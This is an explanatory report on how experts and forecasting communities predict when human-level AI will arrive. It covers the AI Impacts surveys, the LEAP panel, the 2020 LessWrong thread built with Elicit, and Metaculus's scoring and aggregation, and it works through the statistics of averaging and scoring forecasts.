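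Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This can hardly be the whole explanation. The average probability by 2051 is only 20% for occupations, but over 50% for tasks. If both questions describe the same event, the researchers would have to believe there is at least a 60% chance of a major disruption to science by then for this to explain the whole gap.

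The gap may also come from the questions asked just before. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. They named jobs in computing and mathematics most often (91 times), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just thought of a job that seems nearly impossible to automate may well give a later date for automating all of them. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about all occupations without asking the earlier questions first.

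Respondents may also have interpreted the words differently. They may think of an occupation as including physical work and a task as something done at a desk, or they may have estimated when companies would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

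### Changing the curve and the average

Among people who gave probabilities, the median answers about occupations were 0%, 2% and 10%, so the fitted curve determines where the remaining 90% of the probability goes. A gamma distribution through the last two answers has a median of about 160 years, compared with about 230 years for a lognormal through the same two.

Adamczewski found that the choice of family hardly changes the published dates. The average curve moved little when he tried other standard families, a fitting rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, or flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points. He writes that he does not fully understand why, except that most of the gamma fits were acceptable.

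Part of the reason is probably that AI Impacts averages probabilities rather than dates. The medians of the two curves through 2% and 10% differ by 70 years, but at 2116, the year of the published forecast, the gamma gives 26% and the lognormal 22%. Replacing one with the other changes that person's contribution to the average by only four percentage points, and other respondents' changes may go in the opposite direction.

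The averaging rule matters more. Adamczewski replaced the mean of everyone's probabilities with the median. Suppose three researchers give 1%, 5% and 90% for arrival by 2040. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. If they give 10%, 97% and 99% for arrival by 2100, the mean is 69% and the median is 97%. The median ignores how far the minority's answers are from the rest, so its curve starts lower, ends higher and looks more certain.

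The researchers' probabilities that occupations will be automated by 2080 or 2100 split into a large group near zero and another near 100%. The mean lies between the two, at a value few researchers hold, and it can take centuries to reach a high probability. If a quarter of respondents are certain that automation will take more than 800 years, the mean can't exceed 75% before then, even if everyone else is certain that it will come this century.

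| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows follow the published method, although Adamczewski's calculation gives 2110 for occupations instead of 2116. The last row is his preferred summary, which moves the headline date from 2047 to 2073. Most of that change comes from combining the two questions. When he applies his averaging method to each question separately, it mainly narrows the curve and gives median years very similar to the published ones.

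He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it for the practical reason that the result is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities for each year or the median of the years for each probability. He is moderately confident about combining the questions. He argues that most people will remember only one date, and that if they are given two, they can pick the one that suits them.

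The combined date also has a weakness, because 2073 is not the answer to either question. If the answers about tasks and occupations differ because people misunderstood one of the questions, a researcher should find out which and drop it. But AI Impacts already mixes two forms of question whose answers differ by a factor of two, so it would be odd to object to mixing on principle.

Adamczewski also proposes showing how much people disagree. The published graphs have a narrow band around the average curve, which readers can mistake for the range of expert opinion. The band only shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it shrinks when more people take part, even if they disagree as much as before. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. In his combined analysis, a quarter of the researchers put the probability of automation by 2048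 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

This disagreement is also a sign of overprecision. On the question about occupations, the median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, so a typical 80% interval spanned a factor of 2.5. But the middle 70% of researchers gave 50% dates ranging from 20 to 200 years, a factor of ten. Many of their intervals must therefore be too narrow, as with Carlini's readers. The average curve is wide mostly because the researchers disagree with each other.

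### From 2061 to 2042

The average date for machines that are better than humans at every task has moved earlier in each new round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on the first survey, puts the date for occupations 122 years away, in about 2138.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 50% | All occupations, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
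| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for tasks as 2059, and small corrections to the code and data later moved it to 2060. The figures for the latest round come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts received 2,052 answers to that survey, a response rate of 10%, and excluded people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought 21 months earlier. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

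The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. If researchers had kept to their 2016 forecast, it would have fallen only to 37. Most of the change in the forecast date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. AI Impacts had also expanded its sample from two venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the whole group.

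Forecasts of nearer milestones changed much less. In 2023, AI Impacts repeated 32 questions about specific tasks, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. One reason for the difference is that the average curve for human-level AI is fairly flat after its midpoint, rising 30 percentage points between 2047 and 2110, or about half a point a year. A modest increase in everyone's probabilities can therefore move the 50% date by a decade or more.

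It is too early to judge from the dates for human-level AI whether the researchers forecast well. Respondents in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2025, and respondents in 2023 gave the same chance by 2027. 2025 has passed without such machines, but even for a perfectly calibrated group, events with a 10% probability fail to happen nine times out of ten. The steady movement towards earlier dates is weak evidence that the first forecasts were too late. It could equally mean that later respondents overreacted to ChatGPT and its successors.

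Forecasts about specific tasks can be checked sooner. In 2023, the researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2028 of building a payment processing site from scratch, of writing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new one, and of fine-tuning a language model without help. But AI Impacts asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but a task may also be feasible without one if no laboratory has chosen to do it. Counting only demonstrations will therefore tend to date the achievements too late and make forecasts of early dates look worse than they were.

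### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

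LEAP's main results are the median expert's answers. For example, it asks for the year by which AI will reach some level of performance, and reports the median of the experts' 50% dates. This matches Adamczewski's median rule at the 50% point, so LEAP's dates are not directly comparable with the averages from AI Impacts. LEAP also asks for years, the question format that produced the earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

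Portfolio reports that the median LEAP expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories, and that the public expects less than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. The experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, while the public predicted 10%.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

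The condition lets people give a date even if they doubt that AGI will ever arrive. Someone who puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 40% can't name a year this century by which AGI is 50% likely, but she can still say when it would probably arrive if it does. AI Impacts had the same difficulty with respondents who wrote "never".

However, the condition also makes the date earlier. If one expert held both median views, she would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). Her overall probability would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which would happen in about 2062 if she spread the second half of the conditional curve evenly from 2050 to 2100. That is about 20 years after the latest AI Impacts date, even though the AI Impacts definition is more demanding because it includes physical tasks.

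The institute's AGI question depends on what panelists will say, and this kind of question is easy to misreport. For an earlier question, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the closest match to actual progress. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress. The institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under its forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

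The expected share of the panel that chooses "rapid" can be very different from the probability that most of the panel will. The expected share is 23% if every expert is sure that 2030 will be an ambiguous year in which 23% of the panel choose "rapid", and then there is no chance that most of them will. It is also 23% if there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel chooses "rapid" and otherwise nobody does. Another forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects to the choice between three scenarios. Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes, or more than the rapid one, still has to pick one of the three.

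LEAP also includes short-term questions, which should eventually show how accurate its panelists are. One uses a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at an 80% success rate. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' forecast implies that task length will double about every seven months.

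The groups differed more about when a model would complete eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark on May 8, while the survey was still open, so late respondents could use a result unavailable to earlier ones. The question about the end of 2026 closes in less than three months, but the forecasts about eight-hour tasks, working hours and AGI will take years to test.

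## The 2020 AI timelines thread and the Elicit distribution builder

AI Impacts decided in advance which three points each researcher had to give. Elicit, a web tool that the research nonprofit Ought built in 2020, let users enter a probability for any interval they chose and drew a distribution from their entries. Starting that August, fourteen people used it to post their timelines for human-level AI on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

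### Bins of any width

Ought wanted to hand complicated reasoning over to machines in small steps. It turned to forecasting after finishing an earlier series of experiments at the end of 2019 (Ought, 2020).

A user of the distribution builder first set lower and upper bounds for the quantity. She then filled in rows called bins, each with a minimum, a maximum and a probability. To give AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2050, she left the minimum blank, typed 2050 as the maximum and entered 50% as the probability. She could attach a note to each bin explaining its probability.

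Elicit's bins could overlap or leave gaps, unlike the equal bins of the chips-in-bins method. According to Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), users' probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, and the tool accepted inconsistent beliefs. One participant in the LessWrong thread gave three possibilities probabilities of 5%, 50% and 10%, which leaves 35% unexplained.

The software therefore had to assign the rest of the probability. Ought's *Introducing Elicit* describes this step as "fitting a curve and filling in the gaps". Ngo (2020), who worked on the tool, said it built a consistent distribution that captured the user's beliefs as well as possible. Neither description includes the fitting rule, which matters most when the entries conflict. Suppose a user enters 60% for arrival before 2050 and 30% for arrival before 2060. No distribution can match both, because the second probability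 cannot be smaller than the first. A least-squares rule like SHELF's would produce 45% for both dates, while a rule that gave priority to the latest entry would produce 30%.

Users could also press a button to smooth the curve, which could change a forecast without their noticing. The AI researcher Ethan Perez gave a 25% probability to reaching AGI with existing methods between 2024 and 2037. He gave 15% to AGI after 2100 or never, and meant to spread the other 60% evenly over the years to 2100. Those numbers imply a median of about 2054, but the median of his Elicit curve was 2046. He later noticed that smoothing had made the tail slope downwards instead of staying flat, which probably explains at least part of the eight-year difference.

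Unlike The Uncertain Future, Elicit could draw a curve with several peaks. It also offered some of the feedback that a SHELF facilitator gives. An "Interpret" tab showed percentiles and the most likely value, and users who left a bin's probability blank could hover over it to see what their other entries implied. Ngo demonstrated this with a forecast of how many of ten companies would offer someone a job. She imagined that the user would find the median of 1.8 a little low, so she changed the entries until it reached 2.

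Elicit's distribution builder did not show the mean. In Ought's *Delegate a forecast* (2020), staff offered to spend up to an hour on any forecast that a stranger requested. A man who ran courses on overcoming procrastination requested a forecast of his revenue, then asked where to find the expected value. He explained that much of a business idea's value can lie in a small chance of runaway success, which the median does not reflect.

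### The thread's instructions

*Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) asked for each person's "timeline until human-level AGI" and left the term undefined. The graph ran from January 2021 to January 2100. Participants entered their bins, saved a snapshot and posted the link. The organisers encouraged them to explain their reasoning and to overlay the curve of someone they disagreed with.

A single entry covered both "after 2100" and "never", and at least two participants initially put that probability in the wrong place. Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, thought AGI would either arrive through quantum computing in about 2035 to 2037 or never arrive. He moved his remaining probability past 2100 only after a friend told him to. Ben Pace, one of the organisers, accidentally put some of his "after 2100" probability between 2080 and 2100. Both mistakes made AGI this century look more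 likely than the forecaster believed.

Some participants started from a simple historical rule. A user called datscilly assumed that AI research, which had begun 64 years earlier at a 1956 conference, had a 50% chance of lasting at least twice as long before it reached AGI. In general, the rule gives the probability of arrival within *t* more years as

t / (64 + t)

which is 25% within 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. Taken alone, it puts the median in 2084. Datscilly combined it with the possibility that existing methods would be enough, which brought the forecast forward.

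One reader objected that the rule makes the next year more likely than any later year, although people had good reasons to think AGI was not imminent. Another suggested counting researchers' years of work instead of calendar years. Since most AI researchers had started recently, the field's total effort would double much sooner than its age. The rule is as sensitive to this choice of unit as The Uncertain Future's lognormals were to their starting year.

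Perez calculated his 25% for existing methods by multiplying the probabilities of three stages: a 3/4 chance that language models reach human level, a 2/3 chance that adding vision works, and a 1/2 chance that adding useful action works. He then added a second distribution for futures in which AGI needs a breakthrough.

### Different events under one name

Participants chose their own definitions, so their curves often described different events.

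| Participant | Event forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | One model that can see, talk, act and reason | 25% from existing methods, 2024–2037; 15% after 2100 or never |
| Tim Dettmers | A system that makes no "silly" mistakes | Peak in 2035–2037, otherwise never |
| SDM (a username) | An agent that plans towards goals and carries out the plans | 5% before 2030 |
| Rohin Shah | AI that transforms the economy | Median about 2045, in a later update |
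| Another participant | First year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress | Median 2079, later about 2060 |
| Mati Roy | AI better at any task than any human living in 2020 | 21% by 2100; 52% never |

Dettmers wrote that if AGI could make stupid mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would largely agree with Perez. Much of the difference between their curves therefore came from how they defined AGI. Roy's own estimate also depended on wording. AI beating people at any *game* seemed much closer to him than AI beating them at any *task*. He concluded that he had been imagining AI that was capable early but hard to instruct. He later gave a 72% probability to arrival by 2070.

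*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, the organisers' review, concludes that the vague question worked surprisingly well because it showed how people interpreted AGI. A commenter replied that the numbers were not meaningful. To him, AGI could mean anything from a collection of systems that replaces most menial jobs, with a success rate just over 50%, to one system that does everything any person can. A vague question is good for finding out what people mean, but it makes an average of their dates hard to interpret.

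### Who changed their minds

The organisers hoped that seeing the curves side by side would help people find their disagreements and resolve them. They counted two participants, Pace and Perez, who revised their forecasts in the thread, and several people who changed their minds elsewhere.

Pace had given a 30% probability to humanity reaching a stable state in which nobody could build AGI alone. After a reader called this wildly optimistic, he cut it to 15%, a figure that also covered the chance that a catastrophe would stop research. Perez had given 5% to AGI not arriving by 2100, and raised it to 15% after feedback from another researcher, Adam Gleave. Both therefore ended up with 15% on AGI not arriving by 2100, the same figure as Daniel Kokotajlo, another organiser, who later led the AI 2027 project. This may be a coincidence, or they may have moved towards a number that had come to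 look normal.

The organisers thought the format had helped. Bins tied each probability to an assumption, so readers could dispute a particular number. The graph made sharp peaks easy to notice and let people compare the width of their curve with everyone else's. But the organisers inferred this from comments and conversations, and had no comparison group discussing the same question in words alone. The objection to Pace's 30% would have been just as easy to make without a graph.

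Over the following years, several participants revised their forecasts, mostly towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2034 to 2030 within about a year. The participant whose median had been 2079 moved it to about 2060, citing the prospect of massive investment as one reason. He still expected delays from regulation and the difficulty of making AI reliable.

### Averaging probabilities or dates

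The organisers pooled the 14 forecasts into one distribution, with a median of June 20, 2047 and a most likely date of November 2, 2033. The individual medians ran from June 2030 to after 2100. The organisers published these numbers mostly for curiosity's sake, because the participants had not all forecast the same event.

The pooled curve is a weighted average of everyone's probabilities for each date. AI Impacts also averages probabilities this way, but with equal weights. A common alternative is to average quantiles, which means averaging everyone's 5th percentiles, then their 6th, and so on.

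The two rules can give completely different answers. Suppose Ann's belief about the arrival of AGI is normal around 2035 and Bob's is normal around 2065, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average of their probabilities has one hump around 2035 and another around 2065. To find its 5th percentile, note that Bob gives almost no probability to the early dates. Half of Ann's probability must therefore supply the whole 5%, which happens at her own 10th percentile:

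2035 − 1.28 × 3 = 2031.2

By symmetry, the 95th percentile is 2068.8, so the pooled 90% interval runs from about 2031 to 2069.

If we average quantiles instead, Ann's 5th percentile of 2030.1 and Bob's of 2060.1 average to 2045.1. Their medians average to 2050 and their 95th percentiles to 2054.9. The result is a single bell curve centered on 2050, still with a standard deviation of 3 years. Its 90% interval runs from about 2045 to 2055, a period to which Ann and Bob each gave a probability of about one in 2,500.

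| | Average of probabilities | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two humps | One hump |
| Mean | 2050 | 2050 |
| Standard deviation | 15.3 years | 3 years |
| 90% interval | 2031–2069 | 2045–2055 |

Both methods always give the same mean. The standard deviations differ because averaging probabilities adds the disagreement between the forecasters to their own uncertainty (√(3² + 15²) = 15.3), while averaging quantiles keeps only the uncertainty they each stated.

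The evidence on which rule gives better forecasts is mixed. Averaging probabilities worked best in Brown's experiment, but Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler found in 2013 that averaging quantiles did better for professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation.

A plausible explanation is that the right rule depends on why people disagree. Suppose many forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 years, and each correctly states an uncertainty of 3 years. Their errors largely cancel, so the centre of the pooled curve lies close to the truth. Averaging quantiles gives the pooled curve a standard deviation of 3 years, which is already larger than necessary, and averaging probabilities increases it to 4.2 years.

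Ann and Bob cannot be in that situation because their ranges, like those of Carlini's readers, are so far apart that at least one of them must be far too confident. Averaging their probabilities widens the curve to reflect this, but averaging their quantiles does not.

It also matters whether the forecasters expect different scenarios. If Ann believes that existing methods will be enough and Bob believes that AGI needs a new idea, there is no reason to expect arrival halfway between their dates. The organisers proposed that one person could average her own scenarios in the same way. She would make separate forecasts for the cases where scaling is enough, where a new approach is needed and where something stops progress, then weight each by its probability. Averaging probabilities seems the safer choice for AI timelines, where people disagree by decades and often about which scenario is right.

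Perez wrote that he would have changed his forecast more if Elicit had made it easy to average his curve with other people's. The organisers then made him a weighted average, with 25% on his distribution for existing methods, 60% on datscilly's forecast for this century and 15% on later or never. Its median was 2040, and Perez thought it represented his beliefs better, but he suspected double counting because datscilly's forecast already allowed for existing methods succeeding.

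The thread's own aggregate also counted some reasoning twice, because it included both datscilly's curve and another participant's adaptation of it. That participant had moved some probability from the next few years to later ones and smoothed the result.

### Weighting by votes

Each forecast's weight in the aggregate was its comment's share of all votes on comments containing forecasts. Readers may vote for a comment because it is well argued, funny or posted early, or because they already agree with it, and none of these reasons is a record of accurate forecasting. Vote weighting therefore measures something closer to the opinion of the forum's readers than to the opinion of the 14 forecasters.

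When a pooled distribution has two humps, small changes in the weights can move its median a long way. If Ann and Bob have ten votes each, the median of their averaged probabilities is 2050. If one voter switches from Bob to Ann, Ann's weight rises to 55% and the median falls to 2039, while a switch the other way raises it to 2061. If quantiles were averaged instead, one switched vote would move the median by only a year and a half. The real curves were much wider than Ann's and Bob's, so the thread's median was less sensitive to the weights, but it is still a poor single summary of such a group because the most likely date in the pooled distribution was almost 14 years earlier.

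A later comparison in the thread shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of forecaster. A reader entered Holden Karnofsky's published probabilities for transformative AI into Elicit. Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had given it a 10% chance by 2036, compared with about 30% on the vote-weighted curve. His curve had a median of 2060 and put a third of the probability after 2100, compared with a fifth for the thread.

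### Bets from two curves

People can also use two full distributions to set up a bet. A reader of the thread looked for the earliest date at which Kokotajlo's and SDM's distributions differed substantially, and chose 2030. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance of arriving before then, and SDM gave it 5%. The average is 22%, so the reader proposed that SDM pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and that Kokotajlo pay SDM $22 if it did not.

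By their own probabilities, both should expect the same profit:

Kokotajlo: 0.39 × 78 − 0.61 × 22 = $17

SDM: 0.95 × 22 − 0.05 × 78 = $17

SDM was willing to take the bet. Kokotajlo replied that if he won, he would either not be around to collect the money or have much less need for it, so to him the offer amounted to a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of getting nothing. He had already made another bet on the subject. Jonas Vollmer, who helped sponsor that bet, agreed to lend him his possible winnings in advance. If Kokotajlo lost, he would repay the loan with interest, and if he won, the other bettor would repay it. Kokotajlo considered this better than nothing, but still much like an expensive loan.

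The averaging rule also rewards people for understating their disagreement. If Kokotajlo believed 39% but entered 30%, the average would fall to 17.5%. He would win $82.50 or lose $17.50, and his expected profit would rise from $17 to $21.50. This hardly matters in a friendly exchange, but a site that settled such bets for large sums could not treat the curves as honest forecasts.

Elicit later began suggesting bets. When a user imported a friend's curve, the tool showed where the two curves differed most and proposed terms for a bet. Ngo recommended asking "Would I bet on this?" even when there was no one to bet against. Ought's staff often found that they would not bet on forecasts they had just made, and took this as a sign of overconfidence.

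### From forecasting to literature reviews

Ought always intended the builder to become more than a form for typing in probabilities. It planned to have language models turn a phrase such as "most likely above 50" into a distribution, point out inconsistent beliefs and eventually suggest how to break down a whole question. It also hoped to help with parts of larger projects such as Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors.

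Elicit's focus soon shifted from forecasting to the research that precedes a forecast. In December 2020, Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* invited forecasters to try features built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which could perform tasks such as finding relevant publications across thousands of documents. About a year later, Elicit's *GPT-3 Research Assistant* named literature review as the tool's main task. Users typed a question, and Elicit ranked papers and drew answers from their abstracts. By August 2022, Ought was introducing Elicit simply as an AI research assistant.

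The team also stopped developing *Ergo*, Ought's companion programming library, which let people load forecasts from Metaculus, combine them in a model and submit the results. While working on it, the team had come to think that forecasters often needed good research and reasoning about the question more than they needed better software. Ergo's code remained free for anyone to reuse, and the team offered a few hours of advice to any successor project that attracted about five regular users.

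## Metaculus and its questions about general AI

Ergo loaded its forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. Unlike The Uncertain Future or Elicit, Metaculus scores each forecast once the outcome is known, and it combines all the forecasts on a question into a single public forecast. Two of its long-running questions are about when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first general AI system will appear, and more than 1,500 people have answered each.

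### From sliders to 201 numbers

Metaculus added numerical questions at the end of 2016. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explained that users distribute a fixed amount of probability and earn more points the more of it they put on the correct value.

Users shape their curve with sliders. In its general FAQ, Metaculus describes a square slider that moves the peak and round ones that change the shape. The curve is a *logistic* distribution, a bell shape with density

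f(x) = e^(−z) / (s × (1 + e^(−z))²), where z = (x − m) / s

Here m is the centre and s sets the width. The quartiles lie 1.10 × s either side of the centre, and the ends of the 90% interval lie 2.94 × s from it. The site originally used the normal distribution. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* explains that the logistic has "slightly less punishing tail behavior". For example, if a user's quartiles are 2030 and 2040, a normal distribution gives dates after 2060 a probability of 0.04%, and a logistic gives them 0.4%.

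A user can combine up to five of these curves and set the weight of each. The combined curve can therefore have two humps, which The Uncertain Future did not allow. A table below the graph lists the median and quartiles of the user's curve next to the community's. It doesn't list the 5th and 95th percentiles, so to check the tails, a user has to switch to the cumulative curve and hover over it.

The person who writes a question sets its range and decides whether each end is open or closed. If an end is open, users can put probability beyond it, and the table shows how much. For a question about a share of the vote, both ends should be closed, because the share can't fall outside 0 to 100%.

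Metaculus used to store a forecast as the name of a curve and a few parameters, according to older instructions for programmers that Rust Digger reproduces. It now stores the cumulative curve itself, as 201 values at evenly spaced points along the question's scale. A guide hosted by Mintlify lists the rules that these values must obey:

- Each value must exceed the one before it by at least 0.00005.
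- No step may be larger than 0.2.
- At least 0.1% of the probability must lie beyond each open end.

The first rule requires every user to spread at least 1% of her probability (200 × 0.00005) evenly over the whole range. The same guide explains how programmers can build a distribution from percentiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th, by drawing straight lines between them and adding a small uniform component.

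Some questions have a logarithmic scale, according to skills.sh's description of the data format. On such a scale, the compulsory 1% is spread evenly over ratios, so in a range from 1 to 10,000, the stretch from 1 to 10 receives as much of it as the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000.

### Scoring a curve

A score has to depend on the density of the forecast at the outcome, since any exact value on a continuous scale has a probability of zero. Metaculus measures density so that a flat forecast over the whole range has a density of 1. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives this formula for its Baseline score:

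score = 100 × (ln(density at the outcome) − ln(baseline)) / 2

The baseline is 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are open. A flat forecast therefore scores zero. If the outcome falls beyond an open end, Metaculus treats the forecast as an answer to a yes-or-no question about whether that would happen.

Suppose a question with closed ends at 0 and 100 asks what percentage of a test an AI system will solve. Nora and Walter both centre their curves on 50. Nora's 90% interval runs from 44 to 56 (s = 2), and Walter's from 32 to 68 (s = 6).

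| Outcome | Nora's score | Walter's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +126 | +71 |
| 56 | +40 | +59 |
| 65 | −164 | +8 |
| 70 | −220 | −29 |

Nora does better if the outcome is within five points of 50, and Walter does better otherwise. The compulsory 1% limits her losses. Without it, she would have lost 304 points instead of 220 on an outcome of 70.

Nora's expected score is highest if she enters the curve that matches her belief. If she is really as uncertain as Walter, her narrow curve has an expected score of about −6, and entering his would raise that to +41. If she is as sure as her curve suggests, she can expect +95 with it and only +67 with his. In this example, being three times too narrow lowers the expected score by 47 points and being three times too wide lowers it by 28, so the narrow ranges that people tend to state lose more points than overly wide ones.

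This holds for any belief. Let p be the density a user believes in and q the density she enters. Since ln y is never larger than y − 1,

∫ p ln(q/p) ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) = ∫ q − ∫ p = 1 − 1 = 0

The left-hand side is the expected logarithm of the density she enters minus that of the density she believes in. It is never positive, so she cannot raise her expected score by entering a curve other than the one she believes in. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The only exception on Metaculus is a user whose belief breaks the storage rules, for example because she considers part of the range impossible.

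Baseline scores also depend on the range that the question's writer chose. If the range in the example had run from 0 to 200, every density would have doubled, and Nora and Walter would each have gained about 35 points for the same forecasts. The Peer score is based on the average difference between a user's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the size of the range cancels out, and the Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

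Other scoring rules are also proper, but Metaculus chose logarithmic scores because one of its goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences, according to its announcement of the current scores. If a yes-or-no event happens, having raised its probability from 0.1% to 1% changes a logarithmic score a lot but hardly changes the Brier score.

Prizes can weaken the incentive for honesty that a proper score creates. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, notes that honesty may stop being the best policy when rewards are not proportional to scores, for example when only the winner gets a prize. In Metaculus's tournaments, the prize is proportional to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score. Suppose an honest forecast is sure to get 10 points, while an exaggerated one gets 0 or 19 with equal probability. The exaggerated forecast has a lower average score, 9.5, but its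 average squared score is about 180, compared with 100 for the honest one. Metaculus says the method is "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then averages out. Questions about AI are often not independent, since fast progress would push many answers the same way. For this reason, Metaculus typically gives highly correlated questions less weight.

### The community forecast

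To calculate its Community Prediction, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast and numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest. The forecast in position n then gets a weight proportional to

e^√n

On a yes-or-no question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median of the forecasts. For numbers and dates, it is an average of everyone's probability distributions, weighted by recency. The rule from the LessWrong thread is the same, except that it weights by votes.

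The weights strongly favour recent forecasts. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts 19 times as much as the 50th. The question about weakly general AI had 1,516 forecasters in November 2025. With that many, the newest 50 forecasts hold about half of the total weight and the newest 200 hold 93%. Most of the 1,516 forecasts therefore have almost no influence on the median, though a reader who sees the number of forecasters beside it may think that it summarises them all.

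The rule lets the forecast react quickly to news without letting one person move it far. It also means the median can shift because different people have logged in. People who update have probably just read something surprising, and those who see no reason to change their minds gradually lose influence unless they use a button to confirm their old forecasts, which Metaculus calls "reaffirming".

Users can also copy each other. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't influence the rest, but when a question has been open for years, every newcomer sees the current median before entering a forecast. Anyone who copies it can expect a decent score. If many people copy it, the newest forecasts add little information, although the rule gives them the most weight.

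Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to weight and recalibrate users' forecasts. It was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 compared with 0.108 on yes-or-no questions that resolved in 2021.

### How good the forecasts have been

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* scores both aggregates on the site's resolved questions about AI. It uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and the *continuous ranked probability score* for questions about numbers and dates. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Lower is better for both scores.

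| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

If the range is scaled to length 1, someone who put all her probability on a single value and missed by a tenth of the range would score 0.1. The community scored 0.096, so its forecasts were useful but far from precise. Relative to the baseline, the community also did better on these questions than on yes-or-no questions about AI.

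These numbers measure accuracy, not calibration. The ranked probability score is better when a forecast is closer to the outcome, so a forecast can score well even if the outcome falls just outside its range.

Another measure, which is easy to misread, counts how often the community did better than a flat distribution. In a reply to a critique of Metaculus's AI forecasts, Muehlbacher gives the example of the sum of two dice. The perfect forecast gives less probability to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 than a flat forecast over the 11 possible sums does, and one of these six comes up a third of the time. Even the best possible forecaster therefore beats the flat distribution only two times out of three. He also objects to judging AI questions by the last forecast before closing, because many of them closed more than a year before the outcome was known, which is unusual for Metaculus. He thinks scores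 averaged over the whole time a question was open would be more informative.

The number of questions matters far more than the number of forecasts. An analyst described one set of Metaculus data as 45,000 predictions, but it consisted of successive community medians on 557 questions. Each median is nearly the same as the one before it, so the effective sample size is much closer to 557 than to 45,000. It is smaller still for AI questions, because their outcomes are related.

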